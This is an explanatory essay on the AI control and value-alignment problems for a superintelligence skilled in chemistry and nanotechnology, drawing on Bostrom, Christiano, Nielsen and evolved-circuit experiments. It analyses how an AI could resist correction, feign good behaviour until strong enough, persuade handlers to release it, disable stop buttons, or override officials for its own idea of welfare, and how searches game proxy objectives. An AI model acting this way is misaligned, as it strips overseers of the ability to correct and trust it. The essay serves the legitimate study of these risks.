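# The control problem and the value alignment problem for a superintelligence with advanced knowledge of chemistry, physics and nanotechnology

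## What a superintelligence is and why its physical knowledge matters

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is how people could govern the actions of a machine far more capable than themselves. The linked value alignment problem is how to make an AI system's goals match what people value or intend. Both seem harder when the system also has far more knowledge of chemistry, physics and nanotechnology than any human expert, because it might then reach its goals through materials, machines or processes that its makers never thought to forbid.

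### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, instead defines AGI as a system that can quickly learn to match an intelligent human at nearly all the intellectual tasks humans do. The same system could learn to be a composer, a magazine editor, a mathematician or a car mechanic. Nielsen's definition allows for some physical limitations, so a system that would make a poor lifeguard can still qualify.

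The term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) has become hard to pin down. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, suggested that its new model Astra might be AGI or close to it. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser found one researcher who thought AI had passed the mark years earlier and others who thought it still fell short. Musser attributes part of the confusion to people conflating breadth with level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at one narrow thing, whereas the first large language models (programs that learn to predict text) were barely articulate, yet people could ask them about almost anything.

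Bostrom (2003), a philosopher then at Oxford, defined a superintelligence in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at nearly everything, from scientific creativity to social skills and general wisdom. He excluded Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it was good only at chess. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community as a whole. Such groups can do things that no individual could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and they are worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence would be made of.

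Nielsen uses the term artificial superintelligence, or ASI, for a system that can quickly learn to perform far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. The definition covers only tasks where "better" has a reasonably clear meaning and where humans are not already close to the best possible performance. For example, it is hard to say what writing far better than Shakespeare would mean, and no intelligence can beat a well-prepared child at noughts and crosses.

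Bostrom's definition describes what a system can do now, while Nielsen's describes how fast it can learn. Under Nielsen's definition, a system that knew nothing about catalysts on Monday might still count as a superintelligence if it led the field by the weekend. Chemists and materials scientists still find better compounds every year, so human practice in those subjects is clearly some way below the limit of what is possible, though how far below is much less clear.

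### Final goals, instrumental goals and proxy objectives

Suppose a father wants his daughter to be able to talk with her Spanish grandmother. He wants this for its own sake, which makes it a final goal. He needs a tutor, money for the lessons and a free afternoon each week. These are instrumental goals, which he pursues only because they help him achieve something else. He speaks no Spanish, so he judges the lessons by his daughter's mark in a weekly vocabulary test. The mark is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what he wants. A tutor whose pay depended on the mark could raise it by drilling the girl on the test words, and she would still be unable to hold a conversation with her grandmother.

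Researchers use the same vocabulary for machines, and readers can easily read too much psychology into it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of a tax return. Hardly anyone has an inner drive to fill one in. People do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with the things they care about. An AI system could seek money or electricity in the same way, without craving them, because they help it carry out its plan.

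A superintelligence's final goal need not resemble a human one. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom thought it quite possible to build a superintelligence whose highest goal was to serve humanity, and equally possible to build one whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as it could. He also argued that a system with a single clear top goal would tend to keep it, because an agent judges every option by its current goals, and changing them would usually make them less likely to be achieved. This is reassuring if the system's goals are good, but it also implies that a paperclip maker would resist correction. Bostrom granted that the argument may not apply to people, who often have no identifiable top goal. It is also unclear how well it applies to AI systems that acquire their tendencies through training and have no explicitly written goal.

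An agent may want better technology for instrumental reasons. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that, in the simplest form, this means wanting more efficient ways to turn a given set of inputs into results the agent values. If the results are physical objects, the agent has a reason to want engineering that can build more kinds of structure, faster and more reliably, from cheaper materials. Popular versions of the argument tend to drop his condition that an agent gains from a new technology only when the benefit outweighs the resources needed to develop and learn it.

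### How physical knowledge enters the argument

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom gave an early explanation of why a superintelligence's knowledge of the physical world is a concern. He wrote that the combination of its superior intellect and the technologies it could develop might make it "unstoppably powerful."

The argument is that a superintelligence would do scientific research better than any human, and possibly better than all humans combined. Technical progress would therefore speed up in every field, producing both inventions that people already foresee and others they haven't imagined. Software is easy to copy wherever there is hardware to run it, so there could soon be many copies of the superintelligence. It could also improve its own code and design better computers for itself. Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence might take days rather than years.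 If so, the first superintelligence would have no equal, and could bring about almost any outcome and defeat any attempt to stop it.

Some of these steps are less certain than others. A superintelligence would be better at research almost by definition, since Bostrom's definition includes scientific creativity. The claim that better research would quickly yield powerful technology is an empirical one that could be false. Nielsen takes seriously the objection that science depends on a great many facts that people have to observe, some of them over long periods, so an army of super-Einsteins might help surprisingly little. He thinks superintelligence would remove many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones. The claim about days rather than years is even more speculative, and Bostrom offered it only as a possibility in a paper he called a "cartoonish sketch".

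He wrote that a superintelligence would probably develop mature molecular manufacturing, and use it to produce very powerful computers, self-reproducing space probes, an end to ageing and disease, fine control over human moods and motives, and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. He gave no argument that all this was feasible and only cited a 1986 book by the engineer Eric Drexler.

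Molecular nanotechnology, also called molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing, is the proposed building of products by machines that place molecules or atoms precisely. It has little in common with most of what is called nanotechnology today. A US government brochure, *Nanotechnology in Action* (2026), defines nanotechnology by size, as the control of matter at about 1 to 100 nanometres. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. The fine zinc oxide in transparent sunscreen is nanotechnology under this definition. In *Nano-solutions for the 21st century*, Drexler and Pamlin (2013) complain that a size-based definition can include irregular particles of tens of millions of atoms, none of them deliberately positioned. In molecular nanotechnology, a program would set where each atom goes. Tiny machines would bring reactive molecules together in a set order and position,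 whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules drift and collide at random. Large arrays of these machines would make objects big enough to pick up. Ribosomes in living cells do something related when they link small building blocks into proteins under genetic instruction. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation, looked into the subject and found no scientific consensus on whether the full technology is possible.

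The general argument does not depend on this example. It requires only that some powerful technologies remain undiscovered and that a much better scientist could find them. Physics offers a precedent. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that relativity and quantum mechanics were crucial to much of modern medicine, materials and computing, and that they also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He thinks harmful uses almost inevitably accompany the good ones, because a deep understanding of matter makes the world easier to reshape in general. He also suspects that many economists find the danger less compelling than physicists and chemists do because they lack the feeling those scientists get from their training for how much potential is hidden in matter. That may explain some of the disagreement, but it does not show whose intuitions are right.

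Knowledge of this kind also matters because a system that knew how to make what it needs by other means might no longer depend on people. An AI system needs people to run the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines. As long as they do this work, they have some control over the system, and it has a practical reason to keep them alive and cooperative. Great skill at playing chess, writing novels, persuading people or breaking into computers would not remove this dependence, because the power stations would still need staff.

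Bostrom was hopeful about superintelligence. He found it hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence could not at least help to solve, and he wrote that one with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate problems such as disease, poverty and environmental destruction. He also argued that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, "with great care". A superintelligence that came first might help people avoid the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas if advanced nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive its use in war and terrorism and then still face the risks of superintelligence. This argument assumes that superintelligence will eventually arrive whatever anyone does. It also works only if the first superintelligence has the right goals, because one with the wrong goals and a command of nanotechnology would pose both dangers at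 once.

### Giving advice and taking action

How much a system's physical knowledge matters depends on what the system can do with it. Suppose a system only answers questions. An engineer asks it for a better battery, it returns a design, and she decides whether to build it. She can refuse, or show the design to a colleague. If she builds it, she orders the materials herself and will probably notice if the battery behaves oddly.

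If the same system also had a bank account, an email address and a connection to a factory, it could order goods, hire people for the jobs it cannot do and run some of the machines directly. Nobody would have to see the whole plan. The supplier would have an order, the contractor would have a drawing, and the work may look like an ordinary production run to the factory manager. Bostrom expected a general superintelligence to be closer to this second kind of system. In 2003 he wrote that systems that think only about a restricted set of problems may be feasible, but that a general one could take the initiative and make its own plans, so people should think of it as an agent and not merely as a tool.

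Confining a system to giving advice would help, though perhaps less than one would hope. Bostrom suggested that even a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its handlers to let it out. His evidence, which he called preliminary, was slight. It came from informal role-playing games in which a person played the AI.

A superintelligence does not need to persuade anyone to carry out its plan. If it knows far more chemistry than the engineer reading its design, she cannot properly check that design. If she builds it without understanding it, she is carrying out the system's plan.

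A superintelligence would be dangerous even if it were perfectly obedient. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental problem is the power a superintelligence would confer, whether or not it escapes control. An obedient adviser with deep knowledge of chemistry and physics would help a doomsday cult as readily as anyone else.

As of December 2026, AI is strong in mathematics and software, and it increasingly works through agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes agents doing valuable work in software and science. Nobody has announced a superintelligence. OpenAI's leaders still describe it as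 a future development in *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, although *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think it may come as soon as 2027.

If a system understood matter far better than people do and could act on that knowledge, how could people make sure that it pursued its goals only by physical means they would accept, even when it could use means they had never imagined?

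## What people mean by the control problem and the value alignment problem

The control problem, in the narrow sense, is how to keep the power to stop and correct a superintelligence, so that people can try to hold it to acceptable means. The value alignment problem is how to give it goals that would lead it to choose acceptable means by itself. Writers often use the terms differently. Some use "control problem" for both tasks, some use "alignment" for both, and much public discussion uses the words for something else.

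### A warning from 1960

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described both problems in a single sentence of *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wrote that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once they have started it, because it acts too fast and they cannot undo what it does, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want and not a "colorful imitation" of it. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, calls the part about interference the control problem and the part about purpose the value alignment problem.

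If people cannot control a machine, they need to have given it the right purpose from the start. Control would give them a chance to correct a wrong one.

Wiener expected control to fail mainly because machines are fast and people are slow to understand them. Checkers programs that learned could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He thought people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but perhaps only long after it had finished. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know that it is time to use it. Wiener also imagined an automated bottle factory whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

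The bottle factory does not resist being stopped, but later writers worried much more about a system that would have instrumental reasons to prevent people from stopping it. Wiener came close to this idea when he compared intelligent machines with slaves. Owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, and Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. The comparison proves little, because a slave has aims that his owner never gave him, and it is disputed whether a machine would acquire such aims.

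Wiener retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs, to show what a wrong purpose can do. A man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after his son is killed by factory machinery. Wiener's modern counterpart was a machine that learns to fight a "push-button" war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won under those rules but destroyed the nation. The score in the war game is a proxy objective, and the machine has no other information about what victory is meant to achieve.

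### Control as a problem of delegation

The best-known version of the control problem is in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which treats it as a principal-agent problem. Economists use this term for the trouble that can arise when one party (the principal) appoints another (the agent) to act on its behalf. LaCroix gives the example of a homeowner who wants the best price for a house and an estate agent who wants a quick sale.

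This kind of problem arises twice when someone pays for a superintelligence to be built. The sponsor has to get the developers to build what the sponsor wants, and the developers have to get the finished system to do what they want. Bostrom thought that ordinary management methods would work on the developers, but that the system would require new ones. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, uses "the control problem" for both problems, while LaCroix uses it only for the problem with the system.

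Bostrom did not think that developers could rely on watching a superintelligence's behavior and trusting it more over time, as a manager might with a new employee. A system with bad goals might have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

LaCroix argues that a principal-agent problem arises only when some information is hidden, so a conflict of interest is not enough to cause one. In the standard economic model, a principal who knew everything the agent knew could write a contract that made the agent act exactly as the principal would have. When information is hidden, the problem can arise even between parties who want the same thing. For example, two players might both win a prize if one guesses a number the other has picked. Their interests match perfectly, but they will usually lose because the guesser doesn't know the number.

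This analysis fits a system with superhuman knowledge of chemistry fairly well, because the system would hold nearly all the relevant information. But the result about contracts assumes that the principal can offer rewards or penalties large enough to sway the agent. Nobody knows how to do that with a system that might be able to take what it wanted. Its operators could read its plans perfectly and still be unable to change them, so a conflict of goals would remain a separate problem.

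Bostrom divided possible solutions into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what a system can do. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), Danaher explains that the limits should keep people safe whatever the system's motivations. Developers could cut the system off from the outside world, withhold information from it, or test it and shut it down if it crossed some threshold. Motivation selection shapes what the system wants, so that the limits matter less. For a superintelligent chemist, capability control could mean refusing it access to a laboratory, and motivation selection could mean giving it a goal that included the safety of bystanders.

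The line between capability control and motivation selection is a little blurred. According to *Superintelligence 13*, Bostrom counted incentives as capability control, although a reward can influence only a system that wants it. What most researchers now call alignment falls under motivation selection, so in Bostrom's scheme it is one way of solving the control problem.

### Alignment with what?

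The computer scientist Stuart Russell did much to spread the term "value alignment". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, which says alignment fails when people, perhaps inadvertently, give machines objectives that are "imperfectly aligned with our own". Russell also used the language of control, and the book's subtitle mentions "the problem of control".

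The usual illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He got exactly what he asked for, then found that he could not eat gold. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, draws the lesson that people may decide they want a feature and then discover consequences so bad that they would rather not have had it. The magic already did what Midas asked, so making it more obedient would have made no difference, but a way to cancel the wish would have helped a great deal.

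If obeying the words of a request is not enough, a system must be aligned with something else, and Gabriel and Ghazavi describe several candidates. Suppose a health ministry asks a superintelligent chemist to end a disease. A system aligned only with its instructions could satisfy them by killing everyone who could catch the disease. A system aligned with the ministry's intentions would understand that the ministry wants to keep the patients alive. One aligned with people's preferences would also consider what the patients would choose, and some might refuse treatment. Russell favours preferences. Gabriel and Ghazavi object that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, and they would like AI systems to be aligned with values, meaning the things that people ought to promote. Values are a more attractive target, but they are much harder to specify.

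The AI researcher Paul Christiano chose a more modest aim. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he counts an AI system as aligned with its operator, H, if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this intent alignment, for instance in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

The key word in this definition is "trying". Christiano compares the system to a human assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them, when she actually prefers oranges. He has made a mistake, but he was trying to do what she wanted, so he counts as aligned. Learning more about her tastes would make him a better assistant but not a more aligned one. An aligned system could also misunderstand an instruction, overlook a harmful side effect, or build another system that turned out to be misaligned.

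A chemist that was aligned in this sense could therefore still poison people by mistake. Superhuman knowledge of chemistry would make mistakes about chemistry less likely, but the system could not learn from it how much risk the ministry was willing to accept. Christiano would expect an aligned system to ask about such things when the answer seemed important enough, but grants that it might misjudge when to ask.

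He calls his own definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what it means for an AI system to try to do something. One simple answer is that a system tries to achieve whatever its training rewarded. He thinks this is wrong, because evolution optimised humans for reproduction and they do not generally aim to have as many descendants as possible. He finds the phrase "what H wants" even more troublesome. Still, the definition separates the system's motives from its competence and leaves aside what people ought to want. He expects these problems to need very different kinds of work.

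Christiano originally called his subject the control problem, following Bostrom, but renamed it alignment after some people expressed concern about the original name. Alignment is also a narrower term. For example, locking a system in a secure box is an attempt to solve the control problem, but it does not align the system.

### Which problem contains the other

Müller uses "control problem" in two senses. In the narrow sense, it is the problem of how humans can remain in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent. In the wide sense, it is the problem of how to make sure the system turns out to be good by human standards, which he notes people sometimes call value alignment.

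Other writers treat one problem as part of the other, but they disagree about which is part of which. Bostrom treats alignment as part of control. Gabriel and Ghazavi treat control as part of alignment, since their definition of the challenge of value alignment includes keeping AI "properly amenable to human control". LaCroix also places control within alignment, arguing that people value being in control, so a system that escapes their control fails to match their values. He adds that alignment problems arise even in simple AI systems, such as a program that labels pictures, whereas the control problem arises only with very powerful ones.

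The argument is sound within its limits, but it uses "alignment" so broadly that almost any outcome people dislike becomes an alignment failure, and the term no longer indicates the remedy. Locking the laboratory and choosing a better goal are different jobs, probably for different people, so it helps to have different names for them.

A further use has appeared more recently: "AI control" now also names a research programme on how to use possibly misaligned systems safely.

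### One chemist in four situations

The narrow control problem and the alignment problem can come apart, because people might solve either one without the other. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, set out the four possible combinations in a law article which argues that states have an international duty to regulate AI. By an aligned system they mean, at this point in the article, one that helps people to flourish. For the health ministry and its superintelligent chemist, the combinations look like this:

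| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **People have control** | The chemist develops a safe cure. Officials can halt or change the work at any time. | The chemist's goal counts only cases of the disease. Its treatment ends the disease but harms people who never had it. Officials can stop production and correct the system. |
| **People have lost control** | The chemist develops a safe cure and distributes it. Officials could not have stopped it. | The chemist produces the harmful treatment. Officials can neither stop production nor correct the system. |

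Druzin and colleagues rank control over an aligned system as the best case and loss of control over a misaligned one as the worst. They think an aligned system that nobody controls is arguably better than a misaligned one under control, and they call alignment a failsafe in case people lose control.

The chemist makes this ranking less certain. If the ministry controls a misaligned chemist, Druzin and colleagues expect it to correct the system and avert further damage, but it can do so only if it notices the damage. If the harmful effects take ten years to appear, the ministry is in the position of Wiener's patient, with a working off switch and no reason to press it. Even full control of the system doesn't extend to what it has already made, so the treatment stays in the bodies of everyone who has taken it after officials switch the system off.

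This seems to favor an aligned system without control, but only if the ministry knows that the system is aligned. The ministry can't tell the two chemists apart until the side effects appear, because each has offered a treatment that ends the disease. An aligned chemist could also make an honest mistake, and LaCroix points out that a system's values might drift or that it might be able to change them. Without control, nobody can correct any of these problems. A ministry that is unsure which kind of chemist it has would do well to keep control, even if that has some disadvantages.

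A drawback of control is that officials who can stop a harmful treatment can also stop a good one, perhaps because they do not understand it or because an election is near. A patient who died during the delay would have been better off with an aligned AI chemist that ignored the officials.

How an aligned system could be out of control depends on what "aligned" means. An intent-aligned chemist would try to give the ministry what it wanted, which presumably includes the power to halt the work, so the ministry should lose control only through some mistake. If "aligned" means serving people's welfare, the chemist could distribute the cure over the ministry's objections and still be aligned. Druzin and colleagues seem to have this second meaning in mind, since they write that humankind would be at the mercy of a "digital overlord", even if a helpful one.

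In the worst case, officials see the harm and can do nothing about it. Druzin and colleagues stress that people may have only one chance to avoid this, whereas a slower danger such as climate change allows some trial and error. They do not estimate how likely each of the four cases is. Their legal argument requires only that the risk of catastrophe be above zero, which is a much weaker claim than that a request like the ministry's would probably end badly.

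### Whose values, and whose system

People would disagree about how to end a disease, even though few goals are less controversial. Somebody has to decide who gets the first doses, how much risk volunteers may take in a trial, and whether anyone may refuse the treatment. Some people with a condition may not regard it as a disease.

Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that most technical discussion of alignment is about one system with one operator, so these questions hardly arise. They want AI systems to follow principles that the people affected by them would widely endorse. Asking everyone for their views is not enough to settle what those principles should be. They cite the Moral Machine experiment, which collected the intuitions of millions of people about how self-driving cars should trade off human lives in an emergency. Apart from a few obvious tendencies, such as preferring to save more lives,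 the answers were noisy and varied between cultures. People in poorer countries, for example, tended to give more weight to the lives of people with higher status. Gabriel and Ghazavi conclude that a widely held view can still be hard to justify.

Christiano deliberately leaves this question out of his definition. He wants to know how to get a system to try to do the right thing, and he treats what the right thing is as a separate question. This makes the problem more manageable, but it means a system can be perfectly aligned with a terrible person.

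Suppose the chemist belongs to someone who wants to spread the disease, and it does its best to help. It is then intent-aligned. In Bostrom's terms, the owner has solved both principal-agent problems, since the developers built what the owner wanted and the system does as it is told. But the system is badly misaligned if judged by the welfare of everyone else. The two standards agree only as long as the people giving the orders mean well. Druzin and colleagues use both without remarking on the difference. They define alignment in their text by the goals that developers, policymakers or other stakeholders intend, but describe an aligned system in their table as one that promotes human flourishing.

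A superintelligence with good values would refuse to help a bad owner do harm, and the owner would see that refusal as a loss of control. Control and value alignment can therefore conflict, because the more firmly a system holds to good values, the less a bad owner can make it do. That firmness would be a problem if the values were slightly wrong and a well-meaning owner wanted to change them. Whether refusal is a fault or a safeguard depends on whether the owner or the system has better judgement, and outsiders may find it hard to tell.

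### Popular meanings and the mistakes they cause

Outside the technical literature, people who talk about controlling AI often mean preventing a robot takeover. Müller notes that this fear is older than computers. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) find it in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Samuel Butler's "Darwin among the Machines". They describe the alignment problem as a modern refinement of this fear.

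In 1960 Wiener complained that the "man in the street" believed nothing could come out of a machine that had not been put into it, and so assumed that people could always step in and change what it did. For this reason many people had laughed at Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

Fewer people now dismiss the danger from AI. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey result does not show which problem the researchers had in mind, because someone who feared a machine takeover could have given the same answer as someone who feared a terrorist with an obedient machine.

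Official warnings can be just as hard to interpret. At Davos in January 2024, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged world leaders to deal with the "runaway development of AI without guardrails", which he called an "existential threat". He was describing the development of AI, which is something people do, but "runaway" also suggests a machine that nobody can stop, which would be the control problem in the narrow sense.

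Officials and companies also use "control" in milder ways. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Druzin and colleagues doubt that this would work on a superintelligence, which might disable the button or spread copies of itself before anyone pressed it. The title of OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, could refer to control over machines, the companies that own them, or the course of events in general.

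The public came to know "alignment" mainly through chatbots. Nielsen describes the role of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Christiano helped develop this method from the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and the method made ChatGPT far more polite, which users, governments and the media overwhelmingly welcomed. A polite chatbot may be the only example of alignment many people have met. This could explain how the word narrowed to mean politeness, though Nielsen does not measure how many people use it that way.

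Training a model on human feedback changes how it behaves, which is real progress, but it does not mean that alignment is nearly solved. Feedback works best when people can tell a good answer from a bad one, as they can when a model insults them. Hardly anyone could judge a superintelligence's design for a new chemical compound. Gabriel and Ghazavi treat supervising a system whose knowledge goes beyond human understanding as a separate challenge, which would remain even if people had dealt with the system's goals and its tendency to seek resources.

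The popular sense of "control" leads to a different mistake. People are used to technology that somebody controls, and Nielsen thinks many of them find a machine takeover so implausible that they dismiss the whole danger. They are wrong to do so, because in the case of the malicious owner, people die even though the machine never rebels.

The reverse mistake is to believe in the takeover and assume that preventing it would be enough. In a June 2025 postscript to his essay, Nielsen calls this a kind of "AI control fallacy", meaning the mistake of equating control over a superintelligence with safety from it. He was replying to readers who took his criticism of alignment research to mean that nobody should align AI systems. He compares alignment to arm strength for a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. If her arms are weak, strengthening them would probably help, but if she trained only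 for arm strength, her swimming would eventually get worse. He thinks alignment is also a subsidiary goal, which people have mistaken for the main one.

The distinction holds even if one rejects Nielsen's larger argument that the power of these systems matters more than who controls them. Nielsen accepts that keeping control might well be helpful, and it may even be necessary. It cannot be sufficient, because several groups could each control their own superintelligence and want very different things. A ministry that could halt its own system at any moment would still have no say over another group's.

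## Why a goal could be met by physical means nobody foresaw

A health ministry's superintelligent chemist could meet its goal by a method that nobody had thought to forbid. Officials might ban experiments on people who had not agreed to them, the release of untested compounds, and any other unacceptable methods they could think of, but the chemist could still choose one they had not imagined.

### The argument in steps

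An optimiser searches through possible actions or designs and keeps those that score best against some goal. Its designers usually expect it to reach the goal in a particular way, but that expectation affects the search only if they build it into the score or into the limits on what the machine can do. No real search examines every option, because there are usually far too many, but nothing steers it away from the options its designers didn't foresee.

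An agent with more knowledge has more ways to reach a goal. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of showing people in the 11th century two ways to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cool river water over nearby surfaces, but they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a good solution, because they would not know the facts that explain why it works. A superintelligence with new physical knowledge could put the ministry's officials in the same position.

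Now suppose the officials ban the worst methods they have thought of. The chemist will pick the best-scoring method that remains, which might be a familiar one or one that nobody has heard of, because the ban leaves out everything the officials did not think of. As the chemist learns more, the ban covers a shrinking share of its options, unless the officials learn just as fast.

This argument shows only what could happen. A system that knows many unfamiliar methods will still use a familiar one if it scores best. An unforeseen method may also be harmless or even useful, and whether it hurts anyone depends largely on what the goal leaves out. People can test the claim about searching, and two experiments with electronic circuits did so almost by accident.

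### A circuit that needed unconnected cells

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) let a computer program design a circuit by trial and error on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells whose functions and connections software can set. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, each linked only to its immediate neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits configured these cells, so there were 2 to the power of 1,800 possible settings, a 542-digit number.

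The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock or a few timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of either tone lasts at least tens of thousands of times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. It kept the best string and bred 49 new ones, mostly from the better performers, by splicing pairs together and flipping two or three bits in each. Then it repeated the process with the new set. The best of the first 50 circuits gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and after 220 generations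 the best one still did little more than copy the input. At generation 2,550 the output had waveforms that Thompson says "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By about generation 4,100 the circuit had no visible faults. The whole run took two to three weeks and about 250,000 tests.

Thompson then tested which cells mattered by fixing their outputs at constant values, one after another, and leaving each fixed if the circuit worked as well as before. Most of the 100 cells were unnecessary. But fixing any of a few others badly damaged the circuit's performance, even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

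A human engineer would not have designed this circuit. Engineers divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts can affect one another, and reason about each part separately. Thompson points out that without such restrictions, a designer would have to track equations for every piece of metal and silicon in the device. The chip's makers meant the cells to act as logic gates, but a gate is a group of transistors with electrical behaviour that the usual design rules let engineers ignore. Thompson's program had no design rules and measured only the chip's output.

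Even if the ministry listed the methods it allows and banned everything else, its goal could still be met by physical means it did not foresee. Thompson had effectively imposed this kind of restriction. His program could change only 1,800 bits, and it never did anything else, but the settings he permitted had a physical side effect he did not expect. Any list of permitted actions describes them in limited detail, so it also allows whatever physical effects the description leaves out.

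The circuit's unusual methods made it fragile. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the output was no longer steady for both tones. The best circuit also lost about 7% of its score when he moved it to another part of the same chip, although 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

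Nothing went wrong in this experiment, since Thompson got the circuit he had asked for. The experiment also doesn't test whether more knowledge adds options, because the program contained no knowledge of electronics. According to Arbital, a system less competent than people can still be unpredictable because it searches where they don't, which describes Thompson's program well.

### An oscillator that picked up radio signals

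Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a similar experiment in which the search met its target by means that nobody wanted. Layzell had built a board on which programmable switches could connect ten transistors in a great many ways. He wanted a circuit that would oscillate at 25 kHz without capacitors, the components that normally help to set the timing. Transistors hardly ever form an oscillator by chance, so he also gave credit for any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. For signals above 60 hertz, the score was:

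score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, f_target is 25 kHz and *k* is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency among 20 readings rewards a steady signal, and the last bracket is largest when *f* equals f_target. At 60 hertz or below, only the strength counted. Layzell chose this cut-off to avoid mistaking the 50-hertz hum of British mains electricity for oscillation.

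Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but when the researchers checked them with an oscilloscope, they saw only weak signals with a rapidly changing frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that the signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond sampling period to score well. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input impedance the circuits needed to pick up the signals.

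The 60-hertz cut-off resembles the ministry's list on a smaller scale. Layzell foresaw that a circuit might earn credit for a signal from outside, so he excluded the one he knew about. But his formula did not account for where a signal came from, so other outside signals still counted.

The circuits also came to depend on other things in the room. Some oscillators stopped working when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as part of their electrical path, and stopped working when Layzell unplugged it.

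Testing a plan in simulation first may not be a sufficient precaution. Bird and Layzell explain that a simulation includes only the interactions its programmer thought relevant, so it could never have produced the radio. Even their simulation of the successful oscillators failed to oscillate, though it included all the stray capacitance they expected the real circuits to have. A simulated test of the chemist's plan could miss an effect for the same reason the officials did.

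The radio emerged partly because the proxy objective was poor. A longer sampling period might have exposed the unsteady signals, as an ordinary oscilloscope did. A sceptic could add that people remember these two experiments because they are odd. The papers show that such searches can find unforeseen physical means, but not how often they do.

### Predicting the result without the moves

People can sometimes predict what a capable agent will achieve even when they can't foresee its methods. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, illustrates this with a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to predict how their moves would differ, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. Yet he can predict that Kasparov will win, and he would have to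 reconsider his beliefs about the players if Kasparov lost. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport can expect to get there without knowing any of the turns.

A better player's moves have to be somewhat unpredictable to a weaker player. As Arbital points out, anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

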